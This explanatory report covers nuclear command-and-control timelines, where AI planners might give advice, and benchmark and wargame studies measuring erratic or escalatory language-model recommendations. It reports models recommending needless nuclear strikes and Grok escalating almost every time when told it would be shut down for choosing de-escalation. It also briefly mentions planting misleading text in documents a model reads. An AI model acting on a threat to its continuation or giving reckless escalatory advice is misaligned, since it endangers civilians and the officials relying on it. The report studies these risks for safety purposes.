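# Erratic AI recommendations and the record of nuclear near misses

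## How nuclear warning and launch decisions work, and where AI advice enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the sensors, people, procedures and communication links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. Armed forces now want to use artificial intelligence for several related tasks, including sorting sensor data, summarising intelligence and suggesting what to do next. There is no public case of an AI system that is sensible nearly all the time giving wildly wrong advice in a nuclear crisis. The nearest evidence is the Cold War record of false alarms and crises. How much harm a bad input can do depends on where it enters the system, what people can check it against and how many minutes they have. The American system is by far the best documented.

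### From sensor to assessment

Two kinds of sensor warn of a missile attack. Satellites detect the infrared heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars later track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators who investigated a pair of false alerts (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives the order in which these sensors are expected to detect an attack. The satellites would detect all the missiles first. The Pave Paws coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars, known as BMEWS, would detect intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) several minutes after that.

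The radar check is needed because other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a missile's heat, and making the satellites much less sensitive would risk missing a real launch. Such events will seldom also produce a radar track heading for North America. The military calls this cross-check "dual phenomenology", meaning the use of two independent sources of information that rely on different physical principles. It is still the method, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short guide for members of Congress, though newer satellites have replaced those of the 1970s.

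In *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985), an Air Force officer wrote that no significant action followed a satellite report until a second source confirmed it, unless the early evidence from a single source was substantial. He did not say how much evidence counted as substantial.

The reports go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, whose commander judges whether the continent is under threat. In 1980 three other command posts also received warning information: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres. Satellites and Pave Paws sent their data straight to all four posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the result. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two separate displays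 of a submarine attack, but he received radar confirmation of an ICBM attack only through NORAD. An AI program inside NORAD's analysis would process the radar data on an ICBM attack before the other posts received any of it.

### The conference calls

When a detection looks threatening or just odd, the command posts confer. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of call. In a missile display conference, duty officers compare what they see until the NORAD commander judges whether a threat is present. If he thinks one is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts the first protective measures. A missile attack conference brings in the president. According to a White House table of February 1977, held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, a NORAD assessment of "medium"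 or "high" immediately turned a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference.

Most alarms never got near that point. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, another 147 over detections that might have threatened North America, and four threat assessment conferences. A decaying rocket body in low orbit caused one of the four, simulated attack data in the live computers another, a real Soviet training launch the third, and a faulty computer chip the last. Only the training launch involved a missile. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

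The practice has since changed, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* by Blair (2018), a Princeton researcher and critic of prompt launch. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which took over SAC's nuclear role in 1992, now starts most of the emergency conferences, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. Blair wrote that even the close calls of the Cold War did not reach a president, but that in the decade or so before 2018 presidents were told several times of an ambiguous threat still in progress, because more countries were testing more missiles. Key advisers often failed to join these calls in time, and sometimes none did, leaving the president alone with the STRATCOM commander.

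### Alert levels and launch under attack

An alert level sets how ready a force is to act. The general US scale, the Defense Readiness Condition (DEFCON), runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent or under way. Particular forces also have their own alert status. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* lists nearly all the silo-based ICBMs and several submarines at sea as on "day-to-day alert", the most ready status in peacetime. Bombers came off day-to-day alert in September 1991. They now carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, and by Blair's figures crews would need 12 to 24 hours to load the weapons.

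While bombers still stood on alert, SAC's duty controller could send crews to start their aircraft's engines on his own authority, without waiting for the conferences. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, since an aircraft on the ground has only minutes to escape and starting its engines falls far short of an order to attack. After the June 1980 false alarms, SAC told the duty controller to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before sending crews out, under most conditions.

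The Soviet training launch of March 1980 shows how the two tracks ran side by side. The Soviets launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the projected impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to an official note in the National Security Archive collection, SAC's readiness changed at 21:30. Its bombers had begun to react before the Pentagon convened senior officials for the threat assessment conference at 21:32. The president's emergency command aircraft began rolling that same minute. Five minutes later, officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, and the conference ended.

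Missiles in silos have no such half-measure, because launching them is itself an attack. A country can therefore choose to launch under attack, which means firing its missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. Some writers call this launch on warning. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, mainly the submarines.

US policy allows a president to launch under attack but does not require it. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration's 2022 policies confirmed that presidents need not rely on launch under attack, and Brown and Lewis cite a 2013 directive to reduce its role in planning while keeping the option. Blair thought practice had not changed to match the policy. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, on a system built to drive the president "invariably toward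 a decision to launch under attack". The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) presents the opposing case that a president can always wait for more information and would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The two sides disagree about how a president would behave under pressure that none has yet faced. Neither disputes that the option exists, or that under it a warning, or advice about a warning, could lead to nuclear war before any enemy weapon had landed.

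### The launch order and the clock

Only the president can order a nuclear launch, and the president needs nobody's agreement. A military aide with the "football", a satchel of war plans, is always nearby. On a conference call, the STRATCOM commander explains the options and their consequences, and the president chooses, normally from the prepared list. Staff in the Pentagon's war room then ask for a code from a card the president carries. If the code matches, they send the order straight to the launch crews. According to Blair, the order is shorter than a tweet. It names the war plan and the starting time, and includes a code to unlock the weapons and another that crews check against one in their safe.

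Published estimates give each stage very little time.

| Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of an ICBM from Russia | about 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine near the US coast | about 15 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| First judgement by warning crews | within 3 minutes of the first sensor reports | Blair |
| Briefing of the president | as little as 30 seconds in some high-threat cases | Blair |
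| President's decision | 6 minutes or less in such cases | Blair |
| | less than 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| | at most 12 minutes | Brown and Lewis |
| From the president's order to launch, silo missiles | under 5 minutes | Blair |
| From the president's order to launch, submarines | about 15 minutes | Blair |

For a submarine-launched missile, assessment takes three minutes and the order and launch take five, which leaves at most seven minutes to gather the conference, brief the president and decide. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, to tell him that a radar had detected a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The object was the decaying rocket body. Odom said afterwards that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according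 to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### Soviet and Russian practice

Soviet planners faced the same ICBM flight times but worried more than the Americans about losing their leaders in a first strike. Brown and Lewis describe two of their remedies. Grot was a command post cut into granite in the Urals. Perimeter was a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation, which the Soviet Union approved for development in 1974 and deployed in 1985. Its command missiles sat in hardened silos and carried electronics in place of warheads. Once launched, they would fly above the destruction and broadcast the launch order to the surviving ICBMs.

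If Butler was right, the American arrangement created pressure to decide before the warheads arrived, while Perimeter offered a way to retaliate afterward. This was a difference of emphasis, since the Soviet Union also kept a large part of its arsenal at a readiness comparable to the American one. In Russia, too, a warning could reach the president. In January 1995, Russia reportedly mistook a US-Norwegian research rocket for a missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the command suitcase. Far less is publicly known about Russian procedure than about American procedure.

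### Where an AI planner could enter

An AI planner is an AI system, now usually a large language model, that assesses a crisis or proposes courses of action to human decision-makers. Such advice could enter at four points between the sensors and the president, and the evidence that anyone is using it is stronger for some points than for others.

The earliest is the fusing of sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that present warning systems are semi-automated, and human operators still interpret the data. It also reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to filter out false missile tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a Pentagon request to industry with a deadline of 24 September 2026, is much more ambitious. The Pentagon wants software that merges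 radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The output would go to human operators and directly to automated command workflows. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presented the software as an aid to missile defence. Nobody has yet reported the software in service. If such a tool reached the warning centres, it would raise an awkward question about dual phenomenology, because a single program would interpret both of the supposedly independent sources.

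The next step is intelligence assessment, where AI is already in use, though the clear cases come from conventional warfare. Agahi describes how the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made the work much faster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) claims that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the "nuclear enterprise". That is a broad claim from an organisation that campaigns for safety reviews, and the wars it cites, in Ukraine and Iran, are conventional.

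AI can also draft the courses of action from which a commander chooses. The US Air Force has tried this in non-nuclear battle-management experiments, where AI systems supplied thousands of solutions to the problems set, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). For nuclear forces, the public record holds mainly a statement of intent. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop.

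Predicting what the adversary will do next is the least documented of the four. In its request, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for "predictive threat behaviors", and there is little public evidence beyond that. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 US-Chinese statement that humans will control nuclear use, expects most of the current modernisation of US nuclear forces to involve no advanced AI, with planning, intelligence integration and early warning as the likely exceptions. Some nuclear uses of AI are unrelated to crisis advice. In August 2026 the Air Force was looking for an AI interface to the scattered maintenance data for its Minuteman III missiles, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*.

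None of these uses would give a machine the authority to launch, and a president can ignore a briefing that an AI planner drafts. But a president with six minutes to decide chooses among options that other people have prepared, using information that computers have already processed. A 2023 post on the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces takes an example from June 1980, when officers gave weight to a display of random numbers even though their sensors showed no attack. The post argues that if the display had been an assessment by a sophisticated AI system, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its assessment.

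### How a language model produces its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the next token names the recommended action and, at a temperature of 1, "monitor" has a probability of 90%, "blockade" 9% and "strike" 1%. About one run in a hundred will then recommend a strike, and because each later token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer will probably be a fluent case for striking. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that 1% to roughly 0.01%, while raising it to 2 increases it to about 7%.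 At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but that token can still be wrong, and tiny numerical differences between runs can still change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Models that reason at length before answering make thousands of these draws first, so an unusual draw early on can determine the recommendation. Run-to-run variation is the difference between answers to an identical prompt. Rewording the prompt changes the scores themselves, so it can change the answer even at a temperature of zero.

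## What an erratic AI recommendation is and how often models give one

An erratic recommendation is advice far more extreme than the same system usually gives on the same or an equivalent question. The system's usual answer is the baseline because a nuclear crisis seldom has an agreed right answer. Suppose a model answers one question a hundred times and recommends closer monitoring in 97 runs, a naval blockade in two and a nuclear strike in one. The strike is erratic, but the blockades are probably run-to-run variation. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, and a tester should draw it before seeing the answers.

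If a model recommends a strike in only one of 100 runs, an officer who runs it once and gets that recommendation cannot tell that it is rare, because the text will be as fluent as usual.

### Four problems that resemble it

Erratic advice is different from a steady bias towards escalation, though the two are easy to confuse. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) contains clear cases of both. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest resembling a board game. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its rival has none, so a launch wins at once and nobody can retaliate. In one version, Alpha is so far ahead that it will win anyway, which makes the launch pointless. Touchent ran every prompt 30 times. In this version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs, so two officers who each asked it once would have received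 opposite advice nearly half the time. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30. That is a steady bias, and arguably a worse fault, but a few tests would reveal it, and a commander who knew about it could discount the advice.

Sensitivity to wording is a separate issue. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same scenario in Japanese, it never launched. When he kept the English prompt and added an instruction to write all its analysis in English, the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. Each phrasing has its own fairly stable rate, so an officer can get an erratic recommendation by happening to use a phrasing that changes the answer a lot without changing the question. If the new wording does change the question, for example by adding that the state's survival is at stake, a more forceful answer may be reasonable.

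An error in the input can also lead a system that is working normally to give alarming advice. In one 1979 false alarm, simulated attack data got into the live warning computers. A model that read those data and recommended launching the bombers would have given a sensible answer to a false report. Rerunning the model would probably have produced the same recommendation each time, but officers could have caught the error by checking the radars.

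The remaining case is deliberate manipulation, for example by an outsider who plants misleading text in the documents a model reads. Unlike random variation, an attack can be timed for the worst moment. Making a model more predictable can also help the attacker. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, point out that if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, an attack that works once will work every time.

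### Why repeatable answers can still be wrong

Even with the temperature set to zero, the obvious remedy for random variation, a model's answers are not quite repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how one prompt can produce different text at temperature zero depending on whether the server handles it alone or in a batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also attributes such differences to numerical precision.

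Such differences change the answer only when two tokens are nearly tied, but that happens often enough to matter. Joshi and colleagues cite tests in which a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Engineers can prevent this by forcing the additions into a fixed order, though this slows the model somewhat.

Even that removes variation only from the model itself. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other sources of variation in systems that look things up and use software tools: a search may return different documents, a database may have changed, or a tool may fail to respond in time. Fixing the random seed, the starting number from which software generates its random draws, prevents none of these. In a warning centre with live sensor feeds, two officers who asked the same question ten seconds apart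 would probably be submitting different prompts, because the sensor data would have changed.

Even if engineers make the system perfectly repeatable, it may still be wrong. Setting the temperature to zero can make a model always give an answer that it would otherwise give in only a minority of runs. Suppose a model can begin its analysis in three ways. One opening has a probability of 40% and always leads to a recommendation to strike. The other two have a probability of 30% each and lead to a recommendation to wait. With ordinary sampling, the model recommends a strike in 40% of runs. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely opening, so it recommends a strike every time. If the strike opening had a probability of 28% and the others 36% each, the model would never recommend a strike at temperature zero.

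A tester who ran such a model once per question at temperature zero would learn very little about how close it was to giving a different answer. Joshi and colleagues argue that single repeatable runs systematically understate rare, dangerous outputs, and that models which look reliable on standard prompts often fail on paraphrases. Their paper is polemical, but they acknowledge the opposing view of the company Thinking Machines Lab, which treats this variation as a bug to fix. Repeatability has little to do with whether an answer is good, but it is useful for other purposes, such as letting investigators reproduce a bad answer after an incident.

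### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how much models vary on nuclear questions. It is a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis or war and 25 each about arms control, getting nuclear weapons, and stopping another state from getting them. The team then varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1, producing 380,560 responses.

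In the escalation scenarios, the model picks one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal during a war, and some officials favour a high-yield nuclear strike in response. Gemini recommended a nuclear threat, on the grounds that a first strike would be disproportionate and conventional threats might not convey how serious the situation was. Many human strategists might give the same advice, so choosing a nuclear option in this benchmark is not by itself a sign of malfunction.

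In the escalation results below, the first three columns of figures are percentages of prompts, and the last two are percentages of answers.

| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear options | Runs mix "no escalation" and nuclear options | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 17 | 6 | 9.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 42 | 23 | 19.6 | 0.8 |
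| ERNIE 4.5 | 49 | 17 | 9 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 13 | 8 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 | 34 | 13 | 21.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 21 | 8 | 15.1 | under 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | 20 | 8 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37 | 27 | 11 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| All models | 43 | 24 | 11 | | |

All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Five matching answers is a strict standard, and a model that gave its most common answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt would meet it on about 43% of prompts. Such a model would also give at least four matching answers on about 83% of prompts, but the actual figure was 67%. The disagreement was therefore uneven, with the models consistent on many prompts and badly split on others.

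Much of the disagreement was between similar options, such as threatening conventional force and using it. More seriously, on 24% of prompts a model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. The benchmark's closest measure of erratic advice is the 11% of prompts on which the same model recommended no escalation in at least one run and a nuclear option in at least one other. This is only a rough measure, because it includes cases where the model usually recommended a nuclear threat and restraint was the exception, and because nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did.

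Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options in each of the five runs, because an option's position in a list can affect how often models choose it. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from the shuffling. The effect was probably small, since each position received between 16.5% and 22.7% of the answers, compared with the 20% expected if position made no difference.

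A consistent model was not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended no escalation more often than any other, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it recommended nuclear use in some runs and not in others, so much of its apparent aggression was instability.

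Some of the largest differences were systematic. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time on average when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models. These shifts may partly reflect real nuclear doctrine. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

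The benchmark has important limits, most of which Jensen and colleagues list. It is multiple choice, and four of the five escalation options involve threatening or using force. A real adviser could suggest a private message to the adversary, a call to allies or a wait for better information. When the team repeated a sample of the prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. There is also no human baseline, so nobody knows whether experts would agree with one another, or with their own answers a month later, more often than the models do. The team tested general-purpose models in English, without the documents, tools and instructions that a military system would have.

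### When models write their own advice

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tried to measure how much a model's advice varies when the model writes the plan itself, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure. They gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked for a recommendation to the president. In each simulation they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs. Another language model, trained to judge similarity of meaning, scored each pair from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. The inconsistency score was the average over all the pairs.

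To learn what the scores meant, they first tried the method on ordinary question-and-answer texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the style gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning. At a temperature of 1, all five models gave answers that varied well beyond what synonyms or rearranged sentences would explain. At 0.2, the models they could test were more consistent but still varied more than texts with the same meaning should.

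They then set the temperature to zero and wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The rewording alone produced about as much inconsistency as repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0.2. This matters because two officers on different shifts will rarely type the same sentence. When the researchers also varied the countries in the crisis and the role they assigned to the model, inconsistency for most models rose to roughly the level seen at 0.6 or 0.8, although the questions were no longer strictly equivalent.

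The score's main weakness for this report is that it measures difference and ignores severity. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, as high as the most inconsistent set in the study. One answer advised diplomacy through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and holding back further troops. The other advised a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline to Beijing, $200 million for automated ship defences and permission to use flares and sound cannons. Neither plan is extreme. The researchers also found lower scores when they asked about a specific incident, which they attributed to there being fewer reasonable responses. At least some of the measured inconsistency probably reflects how many defensible options a president has.

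### The first wargames and an attempt to calm the models

Much of the current concern about AI and escalation began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each action had a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. Each of five models played each of three starting scenarios ten times.

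All five models escalated to some degree. In some runs, particularly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern behind the jumps. They also reported "high-risk statistical outliers", meaning rare violent actions among mostly peaceful ones. In the scenario that began without a conflict, about 0.2% of the actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions. Each game involved hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5 took 1.2 nuclear actions per game on average.

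A fifth model, GPT-4-Base, did much worse, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Its developer had not trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, noted this in a policy brief on the study. The model's worse results are fairly good evidence that training can suppress wild advice. Because it lacked this training, they reveal little about the models people actually use.

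These sudden jumps may not be erratic in the sense used here, because in a game with eight players a country may escalate sharply in response to a neighbour that has just done so. To tell erratic jumps from reactions like this, a tester would have to restart the game from the same point many times and see whether the jump recurred.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a US–China crisis game in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating teams of six with backgrounds sampled from the first 107 human players. The game offered 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these about as often as the humans did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The remaining differences were systematic. For instance, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts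 to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. The models behaved fairly consistently within a game, and sometimes too consistently, since describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their actions. The results from the 48 teams show how much experts differ from one another, but not how much the same team would vary from run to run, because a team can't replay the crisis without remembering the first game.

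Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought the alarm was premature and set out to show that ordinary users could reduce escalation. They rebuilt the game by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran it ten times under each condition. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38%, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48%. Asking the model to write down thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

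Lowering the temperature, and so the randomness, removed nearly half of the escalation, so a large part of it must have come from unlikely draws, much as with DeepSeek in the later benchmark. The range of scores also narrowed, from about 1 to 12 down to about 1 to 5. The evidence on nuclear use is thin. The unmodified model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across all ten games. With the de-escalation prompt there were none, which is encouraging but could easily change with a larger sample. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A prompt that makes a model gentler may suit a border dispute but do harm where a firm response would have deterred an attack.

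### Tests of newer models

The models in the 2024 studies are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne's study of simulated nuclear crises, found that newer models still differed in how far they escalated and in how variable their escalation was. Training has not eliminated erratic recommendations, but how often models give them depends heavily on the test.

How often a model recommends a nuclear strike depends on the situation and the instructions it is given. Three models appear in both Jensen and colleagues' benchmark and Touchent's game. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 0.01% of its answers to the benchmark's escalation prompts and in every one of its English runs of the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 1.9% in the benchmark and between 53% and 100% in the game, depending on the version. DeepSeek-V3.2's was 0.8% in the benchmark and between 83%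 and 100% in the game. Touchent designed his prompt to be amoral. He told the model that its leaders expected to win, ruled out retaliation and did not mention civilians.

League and Dawson (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and were surprised that the AI players kept finding ways to avoid war. Giving one side extra tactical nuclear weapons did not change this. Nuclear use began only after they gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that a game's objectives matter more than any tendency a model picked up from its training text, but they say they could not tell which explanation was right from three versions of the game and a few runs of each.

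An informal test from November 2026 covers a more recent model. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) described a choice between letting a missile battery kill 1,000 of one's own civilians and destroying it at the cost of 1,000 enemy civilians. Despite the title, the strike was conventional. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 21 of 32 identical runs when the enemy was a fictional country, 27 times when the enemy civilians were Chinese, and never when they were American. Fitoussi published the test on a personal website, partly as an amusement, so it deserves less weight than the academic studies. Still, the 21-to-11 split suggests that the newer model remained inconsistent on a hard choice.

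On an easier question, about a minor naval incident, all five of Fitoussi's models responded with a diplomatic protest every time. When he added a sentence saying that the AI would be shut down for good if it chose de-escalation again, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, even though the sentence had no bearing on the country's interests. A tester who left out that sentence would have recorded Grok as entirely safe in this scenario.

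For reasons like these, Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that ordinary benchmarks cannot show that a model is safe to use in strategic conflicts. He wants anyone who uses a language model in a wargame that informs policy or crisis response to first produce a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use.

### Asking five times and taking the majority

Because a single run may be unrepresentative, a user might ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency, and Joshi and colleagues note that it has produced large gains on mathematics problems. But different lines of reasoning in mathematics tend to reach the same correct answer, and there is no assurance that they will do so in crisis advice.

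If each run independently has a probability p of recommending a nuclear option, the chance that at least three of five runs do so is 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵. If p is 20%, the three terms are 5.12%, 0.64% and 0.03%, so the majority recommends a nuclear option about 6% of the time. If p is 70%, it does so about 84% of the time. Majority voting therefore reduces noise but reinforces bias, because it moves any rate below one half towards zero and any rate above one half towards 100%. More runs strengthen this effect. With 15 runs, the chance that the majority recommends a nuclear option is about 0.4% if p is 20% and 95% if p is 70%.

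In Touchent's game, taking the majority of five answers would cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of pointless launches only from 40% to about 32%. With the added instruction to analyse in English, it would raise the rate from 93% to 99.7%. Voting would help most with a model like DeepSeek, whose nuclear answers came mainly from prompts on which its answers varied, and least with a model that repeats the same bad answer.

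The vote also hides disagreement between runs. Officers who see only the winning answer can't tell whether all five runs recommended a nuclear threat or three did and two recommended no action. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research that links inconsistent answers to low confidence and invented facts, so it would make sense to show the split or to treat a divided vote as no recommendation. A stricter rule would show officers a nuclear option only if all five runs recommended it. That would reduce a 20% rate to 0.03% and a 70% rate to about 17%, but it would not stop GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game. It also would not protect against a false warning, since all five runs would be given the same one.

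## What counts as a nuclear near miss, and the disputed cases

How far a bad recommendation could get before somebody stopped it depends on the rest of the warning and command system. The evidence comes from past incidents, and historians disagree about which were dangerous. The London research institute Chatham House (2022) acknowledged much debate over what counts as a near miss and whether some well-known cases were close at all.

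A near miss is an event that removed some of the barriers to nuclear use without leading to it. A barrier is anything that must fail before someone uses a nuclear weapon, such as a second sensor that shows no attack, an officer who doubts the alarm, a president who waits or a launch crew that checks the code. How close an event came depends on the barriers that remained, however frightening it was at the time.

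How close an event came to nuclear use depends on the strength of the remaining barriers as well as their number. If two barriers remain and each fails one time in ten, the chance of nuclear use is 1 in 100, provided they fail independently. With a single barrier that fails one time in a thousand, the chance is ten times lower. If the two weaker barriers would fail for the same reason, such as two officers trusting the same faulty display, the chance is closer to 1 in 10.

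Near misses fall into four broad types. The examples below all appear in *Too Close for Comfort*, an earlier Chatham House report (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014).

| Type | Example | What failed | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon accident | In 2007 a US bomber carried six nuclear cruise missiles between two bases, apparently without its crew knowing | Checks on weapons leaving storage | Nobody had ordered or wanted their use |
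| False alarm | In 1979 simulated attack data entered the live US warning system | The warning computers | Comparison with radar |
| Unauthorised act | In August 1991 coup plotters in Moscow took President Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase | The president's control over launch orders | Commanders who would probably have refused the plotters' orders |
| Crisis of misperception | In 1999 Pakistan misjudged how India would react to its incursion at Kargil, and reportedly moved nuclear weapons out of storage | Peacetime storage of the weapons | The decision to use them, helped by US mediation |

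A safeguard against one type of near miss may do nothing about another. A lock inside a bomb makes an accidental explosion less likely, but it can't stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning. American officials set numerical limits for accidents early on. In 1955 an Army office proposed accepting a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in the United States, and a 1 in 125 chance for an atomic bomb. An erratic recommendation from an AI planner would act like a false alarm if the planner misread sensor data, and would contribute to a crisis of misperception if it misjudged what an adversary intended.

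### Two catalogues and what they count

Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which somebody contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgement or misperception. They left out weapon accidents. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven the escalation. Their list has 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. Only four were false alarms from sensors or computers, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. Most of the others were crises or wars, and three came from the Cuban missile crisis.

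Some entries look like fairly distant misses, given the barriers that remained. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, was to warn of an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came in 1962, after his arrest. The head of the British intelligence station in Moscow guessed that the KGB had broken the code, and he told nobody in London. Penkovsky's CIA handler passed the warning to his superiors, who made further checks. Even if everyone in Moscow had believed the calls, Western governments would still have had to accept an uncorroborated warning and decide to act on it.

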